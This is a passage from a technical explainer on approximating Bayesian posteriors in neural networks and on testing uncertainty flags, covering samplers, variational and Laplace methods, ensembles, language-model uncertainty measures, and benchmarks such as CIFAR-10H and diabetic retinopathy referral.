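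*Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes an extension that allows the mix of inputs to change. Each old example is weighted by its kind of input's share of the new data divided by its share of the old data. If cloudy photographs made up 10% of the old examples and make up 50% of the new ones, each old cloudy photograph gets a weight of 5. The old examples included no sunny photographs of American tanks, so there are none to reweight.

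## Approximating the posterior in neural networks

A neural network's weights determine its function, so each setting of the weights is a hypothesis. Calculating prior times likelihood for one setting takes one pass through the training data. But Bayes' rule divides by the sum of this product over all settings, and a million weights with only ten possible values each would have 10 to the power of a million settings. Neural networks have no exact formula like the one for Gaussian process regression, because a network's output isn't a linear function of its weights.

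Most practical methods average over a limited number S of weight settings:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/S) Σ p(y | x, wₛ)

If the settings are random draws from the posterior, this average approaches the exact prediction as S grows, and the disagreement among their predictions estimates the epistemic uncertainty. Such settings are hard to find.

### Many weights, one function

Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change a network's output. A layer of 256 units therefore has about 10⁵⁰⁷ orderings that compute the same function. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues, 2026) lists such symmetries among the reasons people often consider Bayesian neural network posteriors impractical.

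Networks with more units than they need also have continuous redundancy. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, analyzes it for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Two copies of a unit can replace the original if their weights are √c and √(1 − c) times the original weights. With c = 0.36, the factors are 0.6 and 0.8, and the copies contribute 36% and 64% of the original output. The sum of the squared weights also stays the same, so a Gaussian prior doesn't favor any particular split, and the weights would remain uncertain even with unlimited data.

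Rügamer proposes counting this leftover variance as epistemic uncertainty. That makes sense for procedures that use the weights directly, such as those that protect important weights while a network learns a new task, but it would be a mistake for a learner that flags inputs, because all these weight settings give the same answer. In one of Rügamer's experiments, as the training set grew from 64 to 16,384 examples, the predictions converged to the true function while the total variance of the weights stayed constant. A flag should therefore depend on disagreement between predictions.

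The symmetries also make sampling easier than it looks. A sampler can explore just one of the 10⁵⁰⁷ orderings without missing any functions, because the others repeat the same functions. It still has to find settings that compute different functions.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* samples from the posterior by simulating a ball rolling over a landscape. Each point is a setting of the network's weights, and its height is the negative logarithm of the prior times the likelihood, so more probable settings are lower. Dividing by the denominator in Bayes' rule would only shift every height by the same amount, so the sampler doesn't need to compute the denominator.

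The sampler gives the ball a random push and uses the landscape's slope to calculate its path in many small steps. The steps have a finite size, so the path contains errors. The sampler corrects for them by sometimes rejecting the end point and returning the ball to where it started. It then repeats the process with a new push, and after enough repetitions the points are draws from the exact posterior.

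Each step needs the slope for the entire training set, which takes about as much computation as a full round of ordinary training. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used 512 specialized processors to run the method on a 20-layer image network, with 40,960 small photographs from CIFAR-10 as training data. Each draw took 70,248 steps. They made three separate runs of 290 draws and discarded the first 50 draws of each, which left 720 networks. The runs took as much computation as 60 million rounds of ordinary training. They meant the results as a reference for judging methods that need less computation, and called the method itself impractical for most real uses.

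Nobody can prove that such a sampler has found the whole posterior. Izmailov and colleagues compared the variation within one run to the variation across all three runs. The two nearly matched for about 91% of the predicted probabilities, although some individual weights differed greatly between runs. This is good evidence that the runs agree about predictions, but the comparison would not reveal a region that all three missed.

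In one cross-section of the landscape, three draws from the same run lay in what looked like separate valleys, a structure that a single bell curve would leave out. For some test photographs, the sampled networks alternated between giving the correct label a probability near 1 and near 0. Each network alone was overconfident, but a learner could flag those photographs by comparing the networks' predictions.

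Earlier experiments had suggested that the true posterior predicts badly unless one sharpens it artificially. Izmailov and colleagues trace most of this effect to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training pictures. The copies act like extra data that the likelihood doesn't properly account for. Without them, the ordinary posterior predicted well on familiar photographs. (It did worse on corrupted ones, for the reasons in the previous section.)

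To save computation, some samplers estimate the slope from a small random batch of examples and usually skip the rejection step, so their draws are somewhat biased. Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Position* that sampling is now practical. It once took 10 to 100 times as long as training, but in recent comparisons it takes about as long as the training that supplies its starting point. On a small regression task, one sampling run predicted about as well as an ensemble of 35 networks. For an image network with 22 million weights, sampling was as accurate as an ensemble and gave better probabilities.

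Sommer and Rügamer developed several of the samplers they recommend, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. They acknowledge that prediction is still slow, because every prediction requires running all the sampled networks. This can take up to 1,000 times as long as running one, even when spread over ten processor cores.

### Variational inference

*Variational inference* replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q and adjusts q until it is as close as possible to the posterior. The usual choice gives each weight its own bell curve, independent of the others, with an adjustable mean and standard deviation. This is the *mean-field* version. Training maximizes:

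average log-likelihood under q − D(q ‖ prior)

The first part is larger when the weights fit the data better, and the second grows as q moves away from the prior. Maximizing the first minus the second is equivalent to minimizing D(q ‖ posterior), because that difference and D(q ‖ posterior) add up to a constant. At each step, the program draws a random number for each weight, multiplies it by that weight's standard deviation and adds the mean. It runs the network with the resulting weights and adjusts the means and standard deviations to increase the difference. This takes little more computation than ordinary training, although the number of adjustable values doubles.

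The divergence D(q ‖ posterior) heavily penalizes q for covering weights that are improbable under the posterior, but hardly penalizes it for leaving out probable ones. If the posterior has several peaks, a single Gaussian therefore usually covers only one of them. Even when there is only one peak, treating the weights as independent can leave uncertain predictions unflagged.

For example, suppose a model of the tank photographs has one weight for tank type and one for weather. The type input is +1 for Soviet and −1 for American, and the weather input is +1 for sun and −1 for cloud. The model multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results to get the photograph's score. A sunny Soviet tank scores w_type + w_sun, and a sunny American tank scores w_sun − w_type. The training photographs give information only about the sum of the weights. Suppose they give an estimate of 1 for this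 sum, with an error of 0.1, and each weight has a prior standard deviation of 1.

| Posterior used | Standard deviation of score, sunny Soviet tank | Sunny American tank |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.10 | 1.41 |
| Mean-field | 0.14 | 0.14 |

In the exact posterior, one weight can rise if the other falls by the same amount, but independent bell curves can't represent this trade-off. They can keep the sum near 1 only if both curves are narrow, which also leaves little uncertainty about the difference between the weights. The learner therefore doesn't flag the sunny American tank.

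In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, Toure and Stephens (2026) write each table of weights as a product of two narrow tables, W = ABᵀ. The entries of A and B have independent bell curves, but each entry affects a whole row or column of W, so weights in the same row or column vary together. This also saves memory, because a 1,000 × 1,000 table has a million entries, while two 1,000 × 15 tables have 30,000 in total.

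They tested the method on several kinds of network, including transformers, the design behind most language models. It used up to 33 times fewer parameters than a five-member ensemble and detected unfamiliar inputs much better than mean-field inference, although ensembles sometimes gave better probabilities on familiar data. The method gives zero probability to any table that isn't such a product. This matters little if the best weights are close to such a product, and Toure and Stephens prove a bound on the extra loss in terms of what the product leaves out. But the correlations the method allows may differ from those the data imply.

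### The Laplace approximation

The *Laplace approximation* starts with a trained network. It measures how sharply the log of prior times likelihood curves downward around the trained weights, and fits a bell curve with the same curvature. The bell curve is narrow in directions of strong curvature, where the data determine the weights well, and nearly as wide as the prior in flat directions. The result is exact for the two-weight tank model. In a real network, the approximation misses every other peak of the posterior, and it can be badly wrong even around the trained weights if the posterior there isn't shaped like a bell curve.

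The full table of curvatures for a million weights has 10¹² entries and would take up about four terabytes. A common shortcut is to keep only the diagonal, but in the tank model this gives the same wrong answer as mean-field inference.

Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, an October preprint, keep only the few directions with the strongest curvature. They find these directions from products of the curvature table with single vectors, so they never have to build the table. The variance in direction j is then:

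variance = 1 / (βλⱼ + 1/σ₀²)

Here λⱼ is the curvature of the average training loss, σ₀² is the prior variance, and β sets the weight given to the data. For N training examples with noise variance σ², ordinary Bayesian updating uses β = N/σ². Edeling and Coveney recommend β = 1/σ², which gives the whole training set the influence of one average example. This is a tempered posterior with a power of 1/N.

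They add directions until the 90% intervals contain at least 90% of a held-out set of examples. On an artificial curve with 50 data points, this took 2 directions with their scaling and 31 with the ordinary one. With 1,000 points, it took 2 and 43, and the ordinary scaling also made the average prediction much worse. On data about concrete strength, with a network of about a million weights, 3 directions were enough with their scaling, but with the ordinary scaling the intervals contained only about 60% of the held-out examples even with 50 directions. The held-out examples also determined when to stop adding directions, so reaching 90% on them is not an independent test.

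Choosing the directions of strong curvature is a serious problem for flagging. The data determine the weights well in those directions, but the flag for a sunny American tank comes from varying the weights in a direction the data don't constrain. In the two-weight model, the strongest direction changes both weights together. If the procedure uses only that direction, every sampled model gives the sunny American tank the same score. Edeling and Coveney have a good reason to avoid the flat directions, since large moves along them can take a real network outside the region where the bell curve is accurate. But their intervals are calibrated for inputs like the held-out ones, and nothing in the procedure makes them wide for other inputs.

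The largest test used a network with about 1.6 million weights that generates molecules as strings of characters. The unmodified network produced 8,692 chemically valid strings out of 10,000. With the recommended scaling, random changes along one, two and three directions reduced this to 6,863, 5,279 and 4,435. With the ordinary scaling, the number of valid strings was almost unchanged. So the variation that gave good error bars for concrete damaged this network. Highfield (2026), in *How Science Works*, a sympathetic account by a co-author of Coveney's, says nobody has yet shown that the method detects chatbot hallucinations.

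### Dropout and ensembles

*Dropout* switches off a random selection of units at each step of training. In 2016, Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving dropout on at prediction time. The program runs the same input through the network perhaps 50 times, each time with different units switched off, and treats the variation in the outputs as uncertainty. This needs no extra training. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) says one can loosely interpret the method as sampling from a restrictive variational posterior.

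Dropout is a restrictive approximation because every hypothesis is the same trained network with some connections removed. How much the hypotheses vary also depends on the dropout rate, which the designer usually chooses. Suppose a single weight of 2 connects an input to the output, and dropout removes the connection half the time and doubles it otherwise. For an input of 1, the output is 0 or 4, whether the weight was learned from ten examples or ten million. If dropout removes the two tank weights independently, the predictions for the sunny Soviet and sunny American tanks also have the same spread.

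An *ensemble* averages the predictions of several networks of the same kind, each trained from different random starting weights, and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. Ten networks take ten times as much computation to train and run as one. The ensemble gives every network equal weight and misses any hypothesis that training never reaches. If training always finds the sunshine rule first, all ten networks will agree that an American tank photographed in sunshine is Soviet.

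In the two-weight model, how much the members disagree depends on the details of training. The type and weather inputs are always equal in the training photographs, so training changes both weights by the same amount and leaves their difference unchanged. If the starting weights come from the prior, the members' scores for the sunny American tank have a standard deviation of 1.41, exactly as in the posterior. But training often includes a penalty on large weights. With this penalty, every member ends up with two weights of about 0.5 and gives the sunny American tank a score of 0. The disagreement disappears even though this penalty is the standard way of including a Gaussian prior in training.

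### Are ensembles Bayesian?

Ensembles work well in practice, and researchers have long argued about why. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, hold that the essential Bayesian step is averaging over weight settings instead of choosing one, and that ensembles do this effectively. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) says that people have "mistaken" ensembles for competitors to Bayesian methods. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) states that this view assumes the posterior can be replaced by a set of single points, one at the bottom of each valley in the loss that training finds. *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) combines ensembles with dropout and derives both from variational inference.

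*Deep Ensemble as a Gaussian Process Approximate Posterior* (2022) says that ensembles lack a proper Bayesian interpretation, and that it is hard to tell in practice whether they approximate the posterior reliably. In *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023) put ensembles and variational methods into one theory, in which both solve an optimization problem over probability distributions. But to prove that their new ensembles reach the best solution, they had to make the members interact. Rügamer cites their work for the criticism that an ordinary ensemble's distribution is not the true posterior.

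Rügamer finds that the posterior and the ensemble match when the network is exactly the right size and the data are unlimited. Both then consist of reordered copies of the true network. These copies all make the same predictions, so the match doesn't help with flagging uncertain ones.

*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* claims that ensembles average over an exact posterior whose prior is learned from the data. The prior with the highest marginal likelihood puts all its probability on the best-fitting weights, so the posterior is the same as the prior. The derivation is valid, but the prior adds almost nothing beyond the fit to the data. All four tank hypotheses fit the photographs perfectly, so every way of dividing the prior among them gives the same marginal likelihood. The argument therefore doesn't determine how much weight the sunshine hypothesis should get, and whether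 a prediction is flagged depends on that weight.

One can also measure how closely an ensemble approximates the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues compared several methods with their Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reference on CIFAR-10 test images. The last column gives the average total variation distance between each method's predicted probabilities and the reference's, where 0 means they are identical.

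| Method | Accuracy | Same top answer as the reference | Distance from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Hamiltonian run, against the other two | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Best of the cheaper samplers | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

The ensemble in the table was closer to the posterior than mean-field inference, which is explicitly Bayesian. Farris, Telari and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification*, also found that ensembles did better than variational networks on most measures, in models of how atoms interact. These results are a good reason to prefer ensembles to mean-field inference. They don't show whether an ensemble's members will disagree about a particular unfamiliar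 input, because the test photographs used for the table came from the same collection as the training data.

### Training a network to do the averaging

All these methods start again for each new data set. *Amortised inference* does the heavy computation once, by training a network that takes a data set and a new input and outputs the posterior predictive distribution. Samuel Müller, Frank Hutter and colleagues introduced *prior-fitted networks* for this purpose in 2021.

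The designer writes a program that generates artificial tasks, and this program serves as the prior. For each task, it picks a hypothesis at random, generates labeled examples from it and hides one label. The network learns to predict the hidden label from the other examples by minimizing logarithmic loss over millions of tasks. It never receives the hypotheses.

Since this loss rewards accurate probabilities, training pushes the network toward the Bayesian answer. For example, suppose the program generates coins with a uniformly random bias and shows the network three tosses of each. Among the coins that landed heads all three times, 4/5 of the fourth tosses are heads, so the best output for that record is 4/5, the same value the integral gave earlier. After training, the network gives its answer for a new data set in one pass.

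The network outputs only the average of the hypotheses' predictions, so it doesn't directly show whether the hypotheses disagree. One can test for disagreement by adding an imagined answer to the data and seeing how the prediction changes. After three heads, adding a fourth should raise the probability of heads from 0.80 to 0.83, while adding a tail instead should lower it to 0.67. As with the trick coin, the size of the change shows how much epistemic uncertainty there is.

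An amortised network can be wrong because the task generator is a bad prior or because the network hasn't learned to average correctly, particularly for data sets unlike those the generator produces. These two problems are hard to tell apart. The question-answering part of Scientist AI would also rely on this approach. Bengio and colleagues want to train it to output conditional probabilities and to estimate how reliable those probabilities are.

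### Language models

A language model gives a probability to each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word, and writes an answer by drawing one token after another. Researchers often measure its uncertainty by asking the same question several times and seeing how much the answers vary.

Answers sampled repeatedly from one model all come from the same setting of the weights, so they are more like repeated tosses of one coin than predictions from rival hypotheses. Varied answers don't indicate ignorance when the prompt asks for a random day of the week, and a model that learned a false date for a battle in training may give that date ten times out of ten.

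The spread of a model's answers can still reflect ignorance. A model that has seen little about an obscure poet may spread its probability over many possible birth years, much as a Bayesian average would. But you can't tell from the samples alone whether the model is ignorant or the question has many good answers.

*Demystifying Uncertainty in LLMs* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) defines epistemic uncertainty as the entropy of one model's distribution over answers, and aleatoric uncertainty as the probability that the model answers wrongly. By the definitions used here, the entropy is total uncertainty, and the probability of a wrong answer is neither epistemic nor aleatoric uncertainty. In the paper's example, a user asks who the present "game minister" of India is, and the sampled answers name several people. After the user explains that they mean the tenth minister of Youth Affairs and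 Sports, the entropy score drops from 0.95 to 0.25. More facts about Indian politics would not have lowered the score like this, because the original question was unclear. Asking the user was the right response, even though the score labelled "epistemic" measures total uncertainty.

Sommer and Rügamer support Bayesian methods but say the benefits are unclear for open-ended writing, where a model can be certain about the range of good continuations and still produce varied text. They see a stronger case when a language model works as a classifier, for example to sort patients by urgency.

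#### Semantic entropy

Different wordings of one answer make the raw entropy too high. *Semantic entropy*, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed in 2023, avoids this by grouping answers by meaning. The program samples perhaps ten answers, groups those that another language model judges to imply each other, and calculates the entropy over the groups. Ten differently worded answers that all mean "Paris" have a raw entropy of 3.3 bits if each wording counts separately, but a semantic entropy of 0. If six mean "Paris" and four mean "Lyon", the semantic entropy is 0.97 bits.

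In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of model and task. On average, it was higher for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning. The models are now old, but the method's main limitation doesn't depend on their age. It detects answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next, and Farquhar and colleagues say it is not meant for errors a model makes consistently.

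#### Adapters

Representing rival hypotheses requires several settings of the weights, but training ten large language models from scratch is usually too expensive. An alternative is to train several *adapters*, which are small additions to a trained model. The common low-rank version (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns a correction to them, which is the product of two narrow matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, a rank of 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Ten such adapters together are less than 4% of the original matrix's size.

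An ensemble of adapters consists of several corrections to a model, each trained on the same data from a different random start. In 2023, Xi Wang, Laurence Aitchison and Maja Rudolph reported that this improved accuracy and uncertainty estimates. A Bayesian adapter instead puts a probability distribution over the correction. Laplace-LoRA, for example, fits a bell curve around an adapter after training and tunes the prior to the data. According to Edeling and Coveney, this makes an overconfident model better calibrated and reduces its loss.

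One can also sample only some of a model's weights. Sommer and Rügamer report that Duffield and colleagues did this with Llama 3 in a 2025 experiment, sampling 218 million of its 8 billion weights. For separating familiar from unfamiliar text, ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.80 and sampling scored 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But sampling also made predictions slightly worse, raising the loss on English text from 4.20 to 4.40. The 0.95 isn't comparable with the 79% for semantic entropy, because recognizing unfamiliar text is a different task from recognizing wrong answers.

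An ensemble of adapters represents uncertainty about what the fine-tuning data imply, but all the adapters share the original model's weights. If the original model has the wrong date for the battle and the fine-tuning data never mention it, every adapter is likely to give the same wrong date. The adapters can therefore agree on an error they share, just as ten samples from one model can.

### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

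A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. This *in-context learning* resembles how a prior-fitted network takes examples as input and predicts the next label. Ordinary text contains many implicit tasks, so training on it might unintentionally produce approximate Bayesian averaging over tasks.

In 2021, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues gave a theoretical argument for this. They assumed that a hidden concept generates each document, and showed that to predict such text perfectly, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far. It can then infer the concept shared by the examples in a prompt. Experiments with prior-fitted networks also support this, since transformers trained on artificial tasks can closely match exact Gaussian process predictions.

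In 2023, Allan Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on varying numbers of linear regression tasks. With few tasks, the transformers predicted like a Bayesian learner whose prior covers only those tasks. With enough tasks, the transformers predicted more like a learner whose prior covers all linear functions, and so did well on new tasks. Raventós and colleagues call this non-Bayesian because the training set still contained finitely many tasks, but it is close to Bayesian averaging with a broader and more useful prior.

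The evidence against the claim is strongest for real language models. If examples are exchangeable, a Bayesian learner's prediction doesn't depend on their order, but in 2022 Yao Lu and colleagues found that reordering the examples in a prompt could move accuracy from near chance to near the best known results. In 2024 Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes tested another requirement, that updating a Bayesian learner on data sampled from its own predictions leaves its prediction unchanged on average. After three heads, the coin learner gives heads a probability of 0.80. Another head would raise that to 0.83 and a tail would lower it to 0.67, and weighting these by their probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.80. They found that several language models violated this condition, and that the models' uncertainty didn't shrink with more examples as it should.

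Transformers can learn to average in a Bayesian way when their training tasks require it, but training on ordinary text doesn't guarantee this. The method that takes the least compute to look for epistemic uncertainty in a single language model is to add an imagined answer to the prompt and see how much the prediction changes. Without that guarantee, predictions may drift on average whatever the imagined answers are. Part of the change then comes from the drift, and the method can indicate epistemic uncertainty where there is none.

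## How well flagging works in tests

The methods in the previous section give every input an uncertainty score. Researchers have tested these scores by comparing them with the network's mistakes, with whether an input came from a different collection, and with the labels that many people gave to the same picture. A method can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

### What the tests measure

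*Selective prediction* removes the inputs with the highest uncertainty and measures accuracy on the rest. Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 photographs correctly. If it refers the 20 most uncertain photographs and 15 of those were wrong, 75 of the remaining 80 are right, so accuracy rises from 80% to 94%. Plotting accuracy against the referral rate gives a curve, and the area under it is the accuracy on the remaining cases, averaged over all referral rates.

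The area depends on the network's accuracy as well as on its flags. A network that is right 80% of the time has an area of 0.80 if it refers cases at random, and about 0.98 if it refers all its mistakes before any of its correct answers. A network that is right 95% of the time has an area of 0.95 even if it refers cases at random.

*Out-of-distribution detection* tests mix familiar inputs with inputs from another collection and check whether the unfamiliar ones get higher uncertainty scores. Any threshold on the score flags some share of the unfamiliar inputs (the true-positive rate) and some share of the familiar ones (the false-positive rate). The *ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve* plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for all thresholds. The area under it, or *AUROC*, equals the probability that a random unfamiliar input has a higher score than a random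 familiar one. If two unfamiliar inputs score 0.4 and 0.7 and three familiar ones score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the unfamiliar input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Scores assigned at random would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

The AUROC doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are, but the mix of inputs that reviewers receive does. Suppose a threshold flags 80% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones. In a test with equal numbers of both, 94% of the flagged inputs are unfamiliar. If only one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, reviewers receive 80 unfamiliar inputs and about 5,000 familiar ones from every 100,000.

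This test also rewards flags on unfamiliar inputs that the network handles well. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that the best possible score for this test is the input's probability in the other collection divided by its probability in the familiar one. That ratio doesn't involve the labels, so it can't reflect whether the network's answer is likely to be wrong.

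### A single network as the baseline

An ordinary network assigns a probability to each answer, which already serves as an uncertainty score. A Bayesian method that takes ten times as much computation should at least flag predictions better than that score does.

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared 23 methods with an ordinary network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used total uncertainty for selective prediction and epistemic uncertainty for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The "near" unfamiliar photographs show things that are easy to confuse with ImageNet's classes but belong to none of them. The "far" ones are pictures of textures and of species from the iNaturalist website. These are some of the results, averaged over three runs:

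| Method | Accuracy after rejection (area) | Near AUROC | Far AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| One network with temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.930 | 0.748 | 0.778 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
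| The same ten networks, as a credal set | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |

In selective prediction, only six of the 23 methods beat the ordinary network. The ensemble did best, by less than one percentage point of average accuracy. Training an ensemble took about 25 hours on one processor, compared with 3 hours for a single network.

The lead was larger for far unfamiliar photographs, where the best methods ranked about 83% of pairs correctly and the ordinary network 78%. For near ones, the best method ranked 80.6% correctly, compared with 77.7% for the ordinary network. That method was an ensemble in which most members start with a strong bias toward a different class. The improvement is modest, and a flag is arguably most useful for near photographs, because people would also easily mistake them for something familiar.

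The last two rows of the table use the same trained networks. The ensemble row measures their disagreement by mutual information, and the credal row measures it by the gap between the highest and lowest entropy in the credal set. Switching from mutual information to the entropy gap needs no further training, and it raised the near AUROC by more than the ensemble had gained over a single network. The credal measure also did better in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

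Temperature scaling, an even simpler change, divides a trained network's raw scores by one number, chosen on held-out data, before turning them into probabilities. This never changes which answer is most probable, yet it was slightly better than the ensemble at detecting unfamiliar photographs that resembled the training data. However, it made selective prediction worse.

The ImageNet ensemble may have been at a disadvantage because its members started from the same pretrained weights and differed only through randomness in further training. On CIFAR-10, where the members trained from scratch, the ensemble had a near AUROC of 0.901, compared with 0.872 for the ordinary network. The credal version of the ensemble reached 0.918. Dropout (0.838) and mean-field inference (0.828) did worse than the ordinary network.

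One shortcut is to train ten versions of the final layer on top of one shared network, instead of training ten networks. On CIFAR-10, the disagreement between these versions had an AUROC of 0.50 for both near and far photographs, which is no better than chance. The versions all received the same internal description of each picture, so they could differ only in how they used it. *Evidential* methods, which train one network to output a distribution over class probabilities directly, also did badly. On ImageNet, one of them had an AUROC of 0.547 for near photographs and 0.564 for far ones.

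Hofman and colleagues also tested active learning. On two collections of tabular data, no method beat an ordinary network that asked for labels on the inputs with the smallest gap between its two most probable answers, and most didn't beat choosing inputs at random. Choosing inputs with high total uncertainty consistently worked better than choosing those with high epistemic uncertainty, the opposite of what the theory would suggest. Hofman and colleagues suspect that noisy inputs tend to lie near the boundaries between classes, where labels are useful. They also suggest that the estimates of epistemic uncertainty may be too poor, in which case the theory could still be right.

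### Comparing predictions with many people's labels

A mistake doesn't show whether a better model would have avoided it. Paplhám and colleagues therefore measure *regret*, the network's expected loss minus that of a predictor that knows the true probability of each label. If a Bayesian learner's beliefs are right, its mutual information equals the regret it should expect under logarithmic loss, so regret is a natural way to check estimates of epistemic uncertainty.

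Measuring regret requires the true probability of each label, but most image datasets have only one label per image. CIFAR-10H has labels from about 50 people for each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, and Paplhám and colleagues treat the share of people who chose each label as its true probability.

One example uses two photographs. In the first, half the people see a cat and half see a dog, and the network gives each a probability of 0.5. Its expected loss is 1 bit, but its regret is zero because nobody could predict these labels better. In the second, everyone sees a cat, but the network gives "cat" a probability of only 0.55. Its loss is 0.86 bits, all of it regret. Selective prediction should refer the ambiguous photograph first, while a system meant to refer avoidable errors should start with the obvious cat. A reviewer who sees only the same picture can help with the cat but not with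 the ambiguous photograph.

Paplhám and colleagues tested fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H and further methods and settings on nine other collections, including images of microscope samples, plankton, trees and faces of different apparent ages. The methods' rankings often differed greatly between tests. On CIFAR-10H, the correlation between the rankings by regret and by detection of unfamiliar inputs was 0.18 for near inputs and 0.04 for far ones, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Chance differences between training runs can't explain this, since the rankings from two runs of the regret test had a correlation of 0.93. On the faces, the correlations between regret and detection rankings were higher, at 0.64 for near inputs and 0.47 for far ones.

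These are the results for five of the methods on CIFAR-10H:

| Method | Near AUROC | Ordering of regret (0 = perfect, 1 = random) | Average regret of kept cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.902 | 0.478 | 0.136 |
| Evidential network | 0.861 | 0.153 | 0.814 |
| SWAG | 0.822 | 0.246 | 0.112 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.872 | 0.476 | 0.191 |
| Dropout (rate 0.1) | 0.834 | 0.540 | 0.197 |

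(SWAG collects snapshots of the weights during extra training and samples new weights based on them. The last column is in natural-log units.)

The ensemble was the best of the fourteen at detecting near unfamiliar photographs but only eighth at ordering its predictions by regret. The evidential network was the best at this ordering, but it also had the most regret. A hospital using it would have far worse probabilities on the cases it kept than one using the ensemble. The ordering column is useful for studying uncertainty scores by themselves, but someone choosing a system should care more about the last column.

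The results also cast doubt on whether current methods separate ignorance from noise. For 13 of the 14 methods, the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty ranked predictions by regret better than the estimate of epistemic uncertainty did. One reason is that true noise and true regret have a correlation of 0.87 on CIFAR-10H, where networks tend to misclassify the photographs that people disagree about. A score can therefore find avoidable errors there by detecting ambiguity, so the test is weak evidence of whether a method detects ignorance.

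The risk and the regret clearly differed on two collections, one of pigs and one of trees, and a method that estimated each of them well could have benefited from combining the estimates. The best combination came only 4% closer to the optimum than the best single estimate on the pigs, and 9% closer on the trees.

Regret itself was a poor guide to which labels to collect. Paplhám and colleagues had a learner request labels for the pictures with the highest true regret, a quantity that a real learner could never calculate. On seven image collections, this method did about as well as random choice or worse, and simple scores such as the entropy of the prediction generally chose better labels. A network can have high regret on a very odd picture whose label doesn't help it with any other picture.

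Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average, but repeated labels also let researchers check it for individual images. Hofman and colleagues tested four versions of the method on microscope images of mouse bone. The prediction sets contained the right label about 90% of the time, as guaranteed. But the sets covered at least 90% of the experts' answers for only 74% to 79% of the images, so coverage fell below 90% for more than a fifth of them.

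All of these results depend on treating people's labels as the truth. If 50 people give a tiny, blurry photograph the same wrong label, a network that predicts that label has zero regret.

### Eye scans

Screening for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can lead to blindness, produces large numbers of scans. It is therefore a natural use for referral, and it became the standard medical test for Bayesian networks. Christian Leibig and colleagues studied it in 2017. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) extended that work to more methods and to scans unlike the training data.

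An expert graded each scan from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced form). Following Leibig and colleagues, the benchmark counts grades 2 to 4 as sight-threatening. International guidelines recommend sending patients to an eye specialist from grade 2. Band and colleagues use total uncertainty to decide which scans to refer to a doctor, because both noise and ignorance can lead to a wrong diagnosis.

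The main dataset, EyePACS, has 35,126 training scans and 42,670 test scans. Sight-threatening disease appears in 19.2% of the test scans, so a network that predicted no such disease for every scan would be about 81% accurate. Some of the labels are wrong, which makes any accuracy figure less reliable.

Band and colleagues designed two tests with unfamiliar scans. In the *country shift*, the network trains on EyePACS and then diagnoses 2,929 scans from India, which are noticeably noisier and come from a different patient population and different equipment. A hospital faces the same situation when it buys a system developed elsewhere.

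In the *severity shift*, the network trains only on grades 0 to 2 and is then tested on 3,524 scans of grades 3 and 4. Many signs of severe disease are stronger versions of the moderate ones, but others are new, such as bleeding into the gel that fills the eye. Band and colleagues therefore expect a good network to diagnose most of these scans correctly but with more uncertainty.

These two expectations conflict a little when the network can refer cases to doctors. If it correctly calls a severe scan sight-threatening but refers it anyway, it gives the doctors more work without correcting an error. The severe scans also all have the same right answer, so a network that called every scan sight-threatening would be 100% accurate on them. Because results on the unfamiliar scans alone could be misleading, Band and colleagues also test mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar scans. A network does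 well on a mixture only if it refers the scans it would have got wrong, whichever group they belong to.

The benchmark measures accuracy only on the scans that the network doesn't refer to doctors, so a score reflects how safe the automatic diagnoses are, but not how well doctors diagnose the other scans.

### Robots that ask for help

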